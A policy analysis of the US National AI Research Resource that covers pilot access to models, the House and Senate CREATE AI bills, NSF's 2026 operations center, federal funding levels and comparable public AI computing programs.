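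None of the projects in NSF's two-year review is about preventing loss of control. The pilot's record therefore supports Colson's argument about testing better than the one about alignment.

### Access to leading models

Safety researchers also need the right models, and the pilot offers two kinds of access. They can download open models and run them on the pilot's machines, as the Northeastern project requires, or use credits to query a company's closed model over the internet. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) listed this second kind of access among the contributions, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both still offering it in January 2026.

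The credits are fairly generous for testing how a closed model behaves. $16,000 would buy about a billion tokens (word fragments) of output from GPT-4o at the prices in the 2025 guide, enough for a million long answers. OpenAI's full $1 million would cover about 60 projects of that size. Tests that run a model as an agent for hours use up credits much faster. Anthropic's original gift didn't support this kind of model testing because it was only for climate research.

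Credits don't let anyone see a model's weights, so they are of little use for work like that at Northeastern. Outside evaluators also sometimes need access to a model before its release or to a version with its safeguards turned off, and credits alone don't provide either.

The matching process may also make it harder for evaluations to be independent. The companies that donate resources have seats on the committee that assigns them. Applicants can ask to keep a proposal hidden from those companies only if they request government-funded resources alone. A team that plans to use OpenAI's credits to look for flaws in OpenAI's model should therefore expect the company to see the plan first. Colson wants evaluations that don't depend on a company's goodwill, and the pilot hasn't provided them for closed models, though OpenAI may well be happy to help, since it set the credits aside for safety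 research.

The pilot is too small for researchers to study the training of a leading model from start to finish. CSET found that all the compute allocated by mid-2024 might have been enough to train GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 once, but not GPT-4. Companies' models have advanced considerably since then. Safety researchers can study smaller models and hope the results apply to larger ones. That seems reasonable for backdoors, but less so for dangerous abilities that only the largest models have.

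### Whether wider access speeds up AI as well

One objection to Colson's argument is that the NAIRR supports every kind of AI research, and most of it is meant to make AI more useful or capable. Supporters often call this a benefit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that bringing more people into the field "accelerates innovation". Because users have to publish their results, companies can adopt any improvement for free. If the danger from AI grows with its capabilities, a program that advances both safety and capabilities might leave people no safer.

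The usual reply is that the pilot is too small to advance capabilities much. CSET compared its capacity, equal to about 5,000 H100s, with Meta's plan to buy more than 350,000 by the end of 2024. Companies already spend heavily on making models more capable, so another university project adds little. Safety research outside the companies has far less funding, so the same number of chips should do more good there. Many of the pilot's projects also have nothing to do with general-purpose AI. A model that recognizes crop pests, for example, doesn't increase the risk of losing control of a language model.

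This is convincing for applied science and for large training runs. It is weaker for new methods, since a team could use a few thousand chip-hours to find a cheaper way to train models, which a company could then use on a hundred thousand chips. The pilot supports work of this kind, and its *Current Opportunities* page features a project on using distributed computing to expand AI training. Research on how models work can also help developers improve them, even when its purpose is safety.

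The net effect depends largely on the share of compute that goes to safety, which NSF's reports don't give. If the share is one or two percent, the AI Policy Network is supporting a general science program with a small benefit for safety. The case for its support is much better if the share is closer to a fifth. Reserving a share of the compute for safety research, as the 2023 bill originally proposed, would answer the objection more directly than pointing out how small the pilot is.

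## The House bill and the routes to becoming law

The Senate committee removed the guaranteed share of compute for safety research in July 2024, but the idea returned in a House bill. H.R.2385, which Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced on 26 March 2025, would have required the NAIRR's operator to give "a significant percentage" of each year's compute to projects on safety, security, ethics and similar topics. In June 2026 Obernolte replaced the whole text with one that dropped this requirement and was much closer to S.4441. The House Science Committee approved the new text with no votes against.

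### The bill Obernolte and Beyer introduced

Obernolte and Beyer based their bill on the first CREATE AI Act as it stood in July 2023, before either chamber's committee changed it. Their bill kept the same steering subcommittee, NSF office and outside operator, the same yearly reviews, independent assessments and safety audits, and almost the same list of required resources, from cloud computing to testbeds.

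The new bill rewrote the program's purposes. It replaced safe, reliable and trustworthy AI with "cutting-edge research" and the "strategic development" of AI capabilities, and it removed the mention of underrepresented groups from the purpose about access. Safety was no longer one of the program's aims, but the bill kept the guaranteed share of compute for it.

The bill kept the same list of eligible institutions and the same ban on people who work for certain foreign governments, but two of its cross-references were wrong. Its definition of the NAIRR pointed to a subsection that didn't exist. It also cited the old location of the list of foreign countries, which Congress had moved three months earlier, so the ban, read literally, might have applied to nobody.

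The new part was section 5605, headed "NAIRR funding". It would have let the NAIRR accept "donations of cash, services, and personal property from the private sector". Personal property means movable goods, not land, so a company could have paid toward a supercomputer, lent engineers or shipped a rack of chips. The section did not cap gifts, ban favors for donors or require their names to be published. Agencies on the steering subcommittee could also have contributed money, but the bill authorized no specific sum, whereas the House committee's 2024 text had authorized $430 million a year. Donations can stop, as the pilot's users may have experienced when three cloud services were paused.

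### What the substitute changed

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) removed most of the bill that Obernolte and Beyer had introduced and renamed it the CREATE AI Act of 2026. The committee's record of the meeting describes Obernolte's substitute as "conforming and technical changes". The substitute dropped the steering subcommittee, the Program Management Office, the advisory committees, the performance indicators, the independent assessments and the rules on scientific integrity. It also dropped the audits of users' research, the guaranteed share of compute for safety and the priority for safety projects when compute ran short.

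Two of the House bill's three purposes, AI research and workforce skills, are worded almost the same as in S.4441, which Young had introduced eight weeks earlier. The third is to expand the country's capacity for AI research. Testing and evaluating AI systems is no longer a purpose.

The substitute also weakened NSF's duty to act. Under the March 2025 text, NSF would have had to establish the NAIRR within a year. Under the substitute, it would have to do so only if its director determined that the pilot "is successful". The substitute sets no criteria for success and no deadline for the decision, so the director could legally never decide. The committee used the same test in 2024, when it also made the duty conditional on Congress providing the money. The substitute drops that funding condition. It still identifies the pilot by President Biden's revoked executive order, but this probably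 makes no legal difference because the pilot continued.

The current NSF would probably call the pilot a success, since it kept the pilot running past its planned end and then funded the operations center. The test would matter more under a future director who wants to save money.

Some safety provisions remain. The operating entity would need staff with expertise in privacy, ethics and civil rights, and would have to train new users in safety and trustworthiness. NSF's director would also have to review the NAIRR's resources for ethical, privacy, security and safety concerns "pursuant to section 5603". But that section covers only eligibility, open source, fees and research security, so the director would have to devise the standards. A review of resources is also narrower than an audit of research. It would cover a donated data set that contained private medical records, but not necessarily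 a user's project to train a model that writes malicious code.

Another gap is that the director "may" choose an operator but does not have to, and the bill gives only the operator the duties to run the portal, train users and publish annual reports. If NSF ran the NAIRR itself, it would have no clear legal duty to do any of these things.

The operator's staff would have to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. A university supercomputer center therefore could not assign an engineer on a temporary visa to NAIRR work, though a student on a visa could still use the service.

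Finally, the substitute deleted section 5605. NSF would instead have to seek partnerships with companies, universities, nonprofits and civil society groups to obtain in-kind contributions. Companies could still give cloud credits, but the bill no longer explicitly permits accepting their cash.

### The committee vote

The House Science Committee took up ten AI bills on 25 June 2026. According to the committee, it adopted Obernolte's substitute for H.R.2385 and an amendment to that substitute from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, both by voice vote. It then approved the bill by 29 votes to 0.

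Foushee's change concerned open source. The substitute required NSF to write guidelines encouraging that the resources used to run the NAIRR be open source. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) extended this to resources that others contribute and added that they should be "interoperable across platforms", meaning able to work on different providers' machines. The committee claims in its summary that this "ensures" interoperability, but the guidelines would only encourage it "to the extent practicable", so a cloud company could still donate credits for software that runs only on its own service.

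Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports Obernolte's concern that, as computing needs rise, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. He wanted it to continue at universities as well, and said the NAIRR would give researchers what they need to develop "safe and trustworthy AI". His substitute mentions trustworthiness only in the title of Biden's order and as a subject for user training.

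Brian Babin of Texas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said in a committee statement that the ten bills would widen access to research, strengthen the workforce and bolster national security. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, was pleased with the bills but not with how the committee had handled them. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), published by her office, she accused Republicans of voting down some Democratic priorities and blocking consideration of others, including measures on data centers, community colleges and young people's exposure to AI. She hoped the House would take up the bills before the Congress ended.

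Those disputes were about other bills, and nobody seems to have fought over the NAIRR. Members voted down a proposal for community college AI centers during debate on an education bill, and Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a data center bill if she offered an amendment to it.

H.R.2385 came out of committee without a funding figure, and nobody proposed one. The same day, the committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the Commerce Department center that evaluates AI systems. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he didn't yet know the right figure.

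### The House and Senate texts compared

The table compares the text the House committee approved with S.4441.

| Clause | H.R.2385 (June 2026) | S.4441 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to establish the NAIRR | Only if NSF's director finds the pilot successful; no deadline | Within one year of enactment |
| Purposes | AI research and research that uses AI; workforce skills; research capacity | AI research and research that uses AI; workforce skills |
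| In charge at NSF | The director | A new Program Management Office |
| Outside operators | One, chosen by competition and merit review, if NSF wants one | One or more, chosen by competition, as needed |
| Other agencies | May contribute money or resources; Energy Department and standards agency to help where practicable | NSF office coordinates contributions |
| Safety and ethics | Review of resources; user training; specialist staff | None |
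| Colleges | Broad definition in the 2020 Act, including some vocational schools | Narrower definition |
| Additional users | NSF and OSTP can admit whole categories of institution | NSF and OSTP can admit single institutions |
| Foreign ties | Excludes institutions that operate in a "country of concern" | Excludes people who work or act for four governments |
| Research security | Two existing statutes | Presidential memorandum NSPM-33 or its successor |
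| Open source | Resources that run the NAIRR or that others contribute | Software that runs the NAIRR or that users develop |
| Fees | Free tier; fees kept for the NAIRR | Free tier; NSF office can spend fees "without further appropriation" |
| Outside advice | None | One advisory committee |
| Annual report | By the operator, on performance, resources and governance | By NSF's director, on "progress" |
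| Money | No sum | No sum |

The most important difference in the table is that S.4441 makes the NAIRR a duty for NSF, while the House text makes it an option. The main reason to put the NAIRR into law is to stop NSF from dropping it when priorities change. S.4441 would do that, but the House text would do it only after NSF's director had agreed, so its protection would be weakest when the director did not support the program. One compromise would be to keep the test but require the director to publish a decision within a year.

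The two bills' foreign exclusions could treat the same person differently. The House text takes its list of countries from a 2022 research law that names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and lets the State Department add others. New York University has a campus in Shanghai. If NSF decided that the university therefore operates in China, all its students and researchers could lose access to the NAIRR under the House text but would remain eligible under S.4441. A visiting scholar on the Chinese government's payroll would be ineligible under S.4441 but could pass the House's eligibility test if the host university had no presence in China. The House's research security rules, which cover foreign recruitment programs and undisclosed support, might still block that scholar.

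The two bills also differ on who could change the research security rules. Under S.4441, a president could change them by replacing NSPM-33, but the House bill relies on statutes, which only Congress can amend.

The House text is stronger on help from other agencies. It would give each agency on an existing interagency committee explicit permission to provide the NAIRR with resources or money. It would also direct the Energy Department, which owns many of the government's largest supercomputers, to support the NAIRR. S.4441 has no similar direction, though the House bill's words "as practicable and appropriate" would let the department refuse when its own scientists needed the machines.

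Most of the remaining differences look easy to settle. The two bills' fee provisions, for example, aim at the same result, although S.4441 is clearer because it expressly overrides the Treasury deposit rule. Neither chamber would have to defend a budget figure, which was one of the differences between their 2024 texts.

### A vote on the bill alone

H.R.2385 is a good candidate for suspension of the rules, a procedure the House uses for bills with broad support. The procedure limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires support from two-thirds of those voting. The committee's unanimous vote suggests the bill could reach that threshold. LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists 35 sponsors, of whom 26 are Democrats and nine are Republicans, including Obernolte. The House Science Committee lists endorsements from the engineers' group IEEE-USA, SeedAI and the Information Technology Industry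 Council.

Support in committee hasn't been enough to get a floor vote, though. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September 2026 that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The first House bill also left committee without opposition in 2024, then lapsed.

If the House passed H.R.2385, the Senate could pass the House text unchanged instead of S.4441, and the chambers would have no differences to resolve. The fastest way would again be unanimous consent, which any senator who still objected to the NAIRR could block.

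### The defense bill

The defense authorization act is an attractive route because Congress passes one every year. The 2020 Act, which defined the NAIRR, became law as part of one. Members of the armed services committees usually negotiate a final text late in the year, and they can add measures that never got their own vote.

The House version for 2027 is H.R.8800, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee approved it on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), three weeks before the Science Committee voted on the NAIRR. Anyone who wanted to add the new CREATE AI text therefore had to do so on the House floor or in the final negotiations. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke,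 *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In early December it was still unclear whether either version, or any final agreement, included the NAIRR.

MeriTalk reported that negotiators left a proposal to override state AI laws out of the previous year's bill, despite Trump's support, after strong resistance from both parties, but kept other AI provisions. The CREATE AI Act is much less controversial than that proposal. Someone in the negotiations would still need to ask for it, and negotiators would have to choose between the House's optional NAIRR and the Senate's mandatory one.

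### The larger AI packages

Obernolte has also put the NAIRR into two broader packages. The older one is H.R.8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced on 27 April 2026, two days before S.4441. H.R.8516 has one section on the NAIRR and another on the pilot. Nextgov/FCW's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026) describes the bill as a collection of earlier bipartisan proposals, based on the work of an AI task force that the two men led in the previous Congress.

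The House bill's breadth is a drawback. It also covers subjects such as fake intimate images, financial fraud and a tax credit for training, so it went to seven House committees. LegiScan's *US HB8516* still showed it as pending in the Science Committee in September. By then, that committee had approved several parts of the package as separate bills, including the NAIRR, the AI evaluation center and AI education, so it has less reason to take up the whole package.

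The second package is a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 423 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers the NAIRR, but most of the attention went to the draft's rules for companies that build the most powerful models. Those companies would have to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and licensed outside organizations would audit them. The draft would also override many state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. As a discussion draft, the package had no bill number and could not go to a vote.

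A package like this might help NAIRR supporters get their section enacted along with measures that party leaders care about more, but a fight over state laws could defeat the whole package.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the rules for leading developers into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R.9925. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) called it a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The bill summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) covers audits, incident reports and risk assessments but does not mention the NAIRR. The sponsors seem to have left the NAIRR out, perhaps because the Science Committee had already approved it separately. In late August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam,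 a Virginia Democrat, was still pushing for a September committee vote. The NAIRR would have to be added back to the FRONTIER Act to advance with it.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The latest recorded action on H.R.2385 is the committee vote of 25 June. S.4441 was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 April, and the only later change on record is the addition of two cosponsors the next day. Both records date from early September, when PolicyRisk still listed the Senate bill as introduced. There is no sign that either bill moved in the following three months.

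If neither text becomes law by 3 January 2027, alone or inside another bill, both lapse, and the committee's 29 votes will not carry over to a new bill. NSF could continue to run the NAIRR under its general powers. The sponsors could reintroduce either version, but the House committee did not approve H.R.2385 until almost 18 months into the current Congress, even though it had approved a similar bill in September 2024. At the same pace, the next committee vote would come in June 2028.

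## The operations center of 2026 and the question of money

On 1 September 2026, while both bills waited in Congress, NSF announced the operations center under its existing general powers. It also had the White House's support. By NSF's account, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 stressed that the NAIRR needed lasting operations and that more researchers needed access to AI resources. GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* adds that the plan called for the NAIRR to keep building partnerships with companies. As a policy document, the plan gave NSF no money or new legal powers. But it made clear that the administration wanted the NAIRR to continue, which had been in doubt since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

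NSF published its call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (NSF 25-546), on 2 September 2025. It offered a single award of up to $35 million for up to five years, and San Diego got the maximum. Full proposals were due on 4 February 2026, almost three months before Young introduced S.4441.

Under the call, the director must spend more than half of their working time on the center. The team should be compact, with leaders from one institution, or from two if the first lacks a particular skill. This is probably why San Diego has only one partner, the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Frank Würthwein directs both the San Diego Supercomputer Center and the new center, and four of the new center's five leaders work in San Diego.

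### What the center has to do

The call and the San Diego Supercomputer Center's announcement give the operations center these main jobs:

- coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that provide resources;
- build and run a single web portal;
- connect data, models and software to the machines;
- train and support users, and reach researchers who don't yet know about the NAIRR;
- set up a forum of users, who will elect its chair and board;
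- measure how well the NAIRR is working;
- take over suitable parts of the pilot.

Counted from the announcement, the center's detailed plan was due to NSF at the start of December 2026. The center's portal should replace the pilot's website by September 2027, and the center should finish taking over from the pilot by September 2028. NSF will then review its performance and decide how much support it gets for the remaining three years. If the center does well, NSF may invite it to apply for another five years.

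Researchers who apply for compute in early 2027 will probably go through the same process as those who applied in 2025, because other teams, which NSF pays separately, still run the pilot's application system, organize the reviews and help users. The center has a year to propose whether to replace those teams or keep working with them, and any handover must take at least six months after NSF approves it.

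The center also has to choose measures of success that match NSF's four goals for the NAIRR: faster discovery, a larger AI workforce, more use of public and private resources, and progress on "AI interpretability, security, and trust". In its call, NSF suggests measuring the number of students and researchers served, geographic reach, patents, startups, jobs, and the share of papers at top AI conferences that acknowledge the NAIRR. None of these would show progress on the fourth goal, which is the closest to AI safety. The center could, for example, count the chip-hours that go to projects on interpretability and security, the figure missing from NSF's reports on the pilot, but NSF doesn't specifically ask for it in the call.

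### What the award may not buy

The call bars the center from using the money to carry out its own research projects, buy or operate the machines that researchers use, or hold competitions to select and fund new resources for the NAIRR. The center may still run minor supporting equipment. So it can help a biologist find a suitable supercomputer and get a program running on it, but it can't use the money to add to the computing power available to researchers.

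The machines and data have to come from other budgets. The largest NSF project is the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which the Texas Advanced Computing Center leads. Its main supercomputer, Horizon, is meant to replace Frontera, one of the older machines in the pilot. NSF expected Horizon to be more than 100 times as powerful as Frontera for AI work and to start running in 2026. NSF described the facility as a key part of a future NAIRR, but scientists in every field can apply for time on Horizon, so NAIRR users will have to share it.

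NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025) requested $201 million to continue building the facility, nearly six times what the operations center will get over five years. NSF asked for another $81 million for fiscal year 2027.

NSF has separately announced $83 million in awards for data systems that researchers across the country can use, and the center will draw on these systems. Another program, worth $100 million, will set up regional AI computing hubs with states, universities and companies. Both programs should make the NAIRR more useful, but they also serve other purposes, and the center doesn't control their budgets.

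### What S.4441 would add

NSF has already created much of what S.4441 would require. Under the call, a NAIRR Program Management Office oversees the center. The office has the same name as the one in the bill and sits in the same part of NSF, the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure. NSF also has a NAIRR Steering Committee that includes partner agencies, although congressional committees cut a similar body from their bills. NSF set up these bodies itself, so it can also close them.

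The table compares the present arrangement with the bill.

| | Present arrangement | Under S.4441 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep the NAIRR | None | NSF must have one unless Congress changes the law |
| Office in charge | Program Management Office, by NSF's choice | Program Management Office, by law |
| Operator | San Diego, after an open competition | One or more, after a competition, or NSF itself |
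| Eligible users | NSF sets the rules | The law lists them; NSF and OSTP can add institutions |
| Fees | Normally go to the Treasury | The office keeps and spends them |
| Public information | Statistics on the portal; a report when the award ends | A yearly report from NSF's director as well |
| Source of compute | Other NSF programs, other agencies and donors | The same |

The duty to keep the NAIRR is the most valuable addition in S.4441. The five-year award offers much weaker protection than its length suggests, because the call makes continued funding depend on the center's performance, the money available and "NAIRR priorities". A new NSF director could decide that AI computing was no longer a priority, cut the center's budget after the 2028 review and let the award end in 2031. Under S.4441, the director could still stop using San Diego as the operator but would have to find another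 or run the service within NSF.

San Diego would probably keep its role if the bill passed. The bill requires a "competitive and transparent process" for choosing operators, and NSF held an open competition with published criteria and outside reviewers. NSF might need to amend the agreement to specify what happens if service is poor, but it would have a good case against holding another competition.

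The eligibility list would make access more predictable. NSF can currently change who may apply by editing its own rules. If S.4441 were law, NSF couldn't exclude all nonprofits, for instance, or limit the NAIRR to universities with large research budgets. It could still reject individual applicants.

The yearly report required by S.4441 would improve public oversight somewhat. San Diego must already send NSF a report on its work every year, but only the report at the end of the award automatically becomes public. Until then, people outside NSF will depend on the portal, which is supposed to show users' research summaries, fields and institutions. The portal could be more informative than the S.4441 report, whose contents the bill doesn't specify. But NSF and San Diego can agree to remove statistics from the portal, whereas NSF's director couldn't legally skip a report that Congress had required.

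None of this would give users more compute. S.4441 wouldn't lift the call's ban on spending the center's award on hardware, and it wouldn't protect the award's $7 million a year.

### What Congress has provided

Fiscal year 2026 gives the clearest picture of what Congress is willing to spend on the NAIRR itself, because both chambers' appropriations committees named a sum. The House committee proposed $25 million for the pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The council's *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) reports that the Senate committee proposed $30 million and wanted NSF to brief it on what the agency would need for "full realization of the NAIRR" as the Task Force had planned it. The Task Force's plan was by then two and a half years old, and $30 million was less than 7 percent of its average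 yearly cost.

Congress settled on the Senate's figure of $30 million. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* describes the money as new appropriations, and the University of Colorado lists it among the highlights of the final package. Congress funded the NAIRR by name but had not authorized it as a permanent program.

NSF's overall funding matters more, because the agency supports the NAIRR's machines, data and users through many other programs. The figures for 2024 to 2026 and the 2027 request come from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

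| Fiscal year | NSF's request | What Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $11.35 billion | $9.06 billion |
| 2025 | $10.18 billion | $8.83 billion |
| 2026 | $3.90 billion | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion, plus $900 million for an Antarctic ship | Not settled by early December 2026 |

The 2025 total leaves out $234 million for construction, so some other reports show a larger drop in 2026. Counting that money, NSF's budget still fell only about 3 percent in 2026, although the Trump administration had asked Congress to cut it by more than half. The research account, which pays for most of NSF's work, has stayed at $7.18 billion for three years.

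The request for 2027 would again cut NSF by about 55 percent. It lists AI as a priority but would reduce AI spending from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million. It includes a promise to move the NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage", but the chapter on AI gives no sum for this. The directorate that includes the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which manages the NAIRR, would lose 63 percent of its 2025 budget. NSF could protect the NAIRR from such a cut only by cutting the rest of computer science more deeply.

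The House committee wants a smaller cut. It approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to the American Educational Research Association's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would give NSF $7 billion, which is $1.75 billion less than in 2026 by the University of Washington's count.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the spending bill on 12 November. According to *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (Gerard, 2026), the bill would keep NSF's funding level or raise it slightly, and it rejects the large cuts to research. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which sets out how the committee wants agencies to use the money, supports AI research at NSF as a way to make the country more competitive.

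The two chambers still have to agree. A stopgap law that keeps agencies running expires on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The advocacy group also warns that without stronger conditions in the final law, the administration could delay or redirect research money that Congress has approved. Even a generous appropriation might then reach the NAIRR late or not at all.

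### $7 million a year

The center's $35 million comes to $7 million a year. If an experienced engineer or trainer costs $200,000 a year with benefits and overheads, the yearly amount would pay for 35 people, with no money left for anything else.

The Task Force estimated that the operating entity would need $370 million over six years, or about $62 million a year, almost nine times what the center gets. Part of the difference is that the Task Force's operator would have handled applications and user support from the start, while the center can rely for now on the pilot's teams, which are paid separately. The center's award therefore understates what NSF spends on running the NAIRR.

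The Task Force was also planning for up to 150,000 users. Its operating budget came to roughly $410 per user a year, and at that rate $7 million would cover about 17,000 people. This measure is crude because a portal costs much the same to build for a thousand users as for ten thousand. But the pilot had reached about 600 research teams and 6,000 students by spring 2026, so the center seems to have enough money for a service that size, with some room to grow, though it doesn't have enough for the NAIRR the Task Force described.

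The shortage of money for machines and data is larger. The Task Force estimated that these resources would cost $2.25 billion over six years, or $375 million a year. The center's award covers none of this. Even if NSF spent all of the $30 million for 2026 on resources, that would cover only 8 percent of the yearly estimate.

Suppose instead that NSF paid the center out of the $30 million and spent the remaining $23 million on compute. At the earlier estimate of about $440,000 to buy and run a machine with eight A100s, NSF could afford about 52 machines, or some 420 chips. DeltaAI alone has 456 H100s, which are newer and faster. Buying that many machines every year would be useful, but it would fall far short of the demand already seen in the pilot.

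These comparisons leave out what NSF and other agencies spend on machines that NAIRR users share. Including the Leadership-Class Computing Facility brings federal spending on resources much closer to the Task Force's figure, at least in 2026. Congress gave NSF's construction account the full $251 million the agency had requested that year, most of it for the facility. But the Task Force wanted purchases every two years, and a single large machine in Austin will become outdated.

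### Whether donations can take the place of federal money

When House sponsors Obernolte and Beyer introduced H.R.2385 in March 2025, they said the NAIRR would work "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure", as quoted by the Computing Research Association. Partners would contribute cloud computing, storage, data, models and teaching tools, and the NAIRR would make better use of existing equipment.

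The Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computing researchers, warned in April 2025 that if Congress didn't fund the NAIRR, NSF would have to take the money from the rest of its budget, and that private donations were unlikely to make up the difference. It asked whether a NAIRR without federal support would be prudent while NSF faced large cuts. For example, a professor who gained 10,000 free chip-hours but lost the grant that paid two doctoral students might be worse off.

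Companies have been willing to give the pilot a lot. At its launch, Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged $50 million in support, more than Congress set aside for the NAIRR in 2026. In September 2026, NSF still counted more than 25 private partners. For a service of the pilot's size, the sponsors were right that donations can replace a good deal of public spending.

Credits are worth less than the same amount in cash, though. The earlier price comparison suggests that renting a machine costs about 50% more than owning it, so $50 million in cloud credits might provide as much computing as about $34 million spent on public machines. Donors also choose what to give and when to stop. While three of the pilot's cloud services were paused, most of the government-funded machines stayed available.

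The sponsors' point about existing equipment is even weaker as an argument about cost. Most of that equipment belongs to agencies and universities that bought it with federal money, and someone has to replace it when it wears out. The bill's own cost could stay low because the expense appears elsewhere in the budget, such as in the $201 million for Austin.

Cash gifts are unlikely to be large enough either. NSF budgeted for $40 million a year in donations across all its programs in 2025, 2026 and 2027. If all of that went to the NAIRR, it would cover about a ninth of the Task Force's estimate for resources. The House committee also seems to have given up little when it removed the section on cash donations from H.R.2385, because NSF already plans to receive such gifts.

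Companies may give more when the government pays too. NSF put $75 million into a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open AI models for science, and Nvidia doubled the budget by adding $77 million. The project still required a large public contribution. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, found in a study that the cost of hardware and the number of researchers who need it were growing faster than public investment, and they urged NSF to form more partnerships with vendors and other agencies.

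### Whether the NAIRR has taken money from other research

The Computing Research Association's main fear hasn't come true yet. Congress provided money for 2026 and rejected the deep cuts that would have forced NSF to choose between the NAIRR and ordinary grants. It also barred NSF from cutting any research directorate by more than 5 percent, according to the University of Colorado, so the agency couldn't close a whole field to pay for AI computing.

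But the research account didn't grow. If Congress reserves $30 million of it for one program, any part of that money NSF wasn't already spending on the pilot has to come from other programs. The sum is about 0.4 percent of the account, so the harm to any one field would be hard to notice. Computer science could be affected more, because the 5 percent limit protects directorates as a whole but doesn't stop NSF from moving money between programs inside one.

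Starting in April 2025, NSF canceled many research grants, including some on AI and on detecting deepfakes. GovExec reports that the cancellations followed investigations by the Department of Government Efficiency, which judged the grants too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. The NAIRR wasn't the cause, so the cancellations aren't evidence for the Computing Research Association's warning.

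The warning could still prove right in 2027 or later. If Congress had accepted the administration's request for 2027, the $30 million would have been almost 9 percent of the computing directorate's budget, compared with about 3 percent in 2025. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior science adviser, said in July 2026 that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. The $5 billion pledge would increase support for AI while that overall funding fell. If AI computing becomes one of the few parts of the science budget that grows, people who need salaries or laboratory equipment will reasonably see it as competing with them for money.

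### Fees and a duty without money

Fees could ease the conflict only a little. At $2 per chip-hour, the NAIRR would have to sell 15 million hours a year to raise another $30 million. That is about half of what the pilot's main federally supported machines could supply if they ran nonstop. Those hours would no longer be available free to students and academics, and the universities that own the machines would expect a share of the income. Fees make more sense for covering the cost of small companies' own use than for funding everyone else's.

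S.4441 would make the Computing Research Association's concern more pressing, because NSF would have to maintain a NAIRR even in a year when Congress gave it no money to do so. But the bill sets no minimum amount of compute, so NSF could probably comply with a portal, a small staff and a few hours on existing machines. In such a year, NSF might divert as little as a few million dollars from other research.

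Congress could instead make the duty depend on funding, as the House committee did in its 2024 bill. That would protect NSF's other grants but let a future Congress end the NAIRR by not funding it. Authorizing a yearly sum would modestly improve either version by giving appropriators a target and letting other researchers see how much of NSF's budget the NAIRR was supposed to take.

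## Public AI computing at the Energy Department, in the states and abroad

NSF can run the NAIRR on a small budget because other institutions pay for the machines. Several governments have instead bought their own AI supercomputers. The Energy Department is adding them at its national laboratories for the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. New York State has two for its universities, and Britain has two for researchers and small companies. The European Union is opening a network of AI Factories, which are public supercomputers with data and support staff. California law calls for a public computing cluster, but the state has not funded one.

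The table compares these programs with the NAIRR. The chips differ in make and age, so a program with more of them doesn't necessarily have more computing power. Most of the Genesis figures come from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) and the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). New York's figures come from UBNow (2026) and Empire AI's *Who We Are*. Britain's come from two government notices, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), and Europe's come from EuroHPC JU (2026), ERA Portal Austria (2026) and the Publications Office of the EU.

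| Program | Legal basis | Money | Hardware | Who can use it | State of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | NSF's general powers | $30 million for fiscal year 2026; $35 million over five years for the operations center | Machines that others own | US-based researchers, teachers and students | Pilot running; center due to finish taking over by September 2028 |
| Genesis Mission | Executive order, November 2025 | More than $5 billion announced across agencies (July 2026) | Lux, with AMD MI355X chips (2026); Discovery due in 2028 | National laboratories and teams that win awards | 297 projects (October 2026) |
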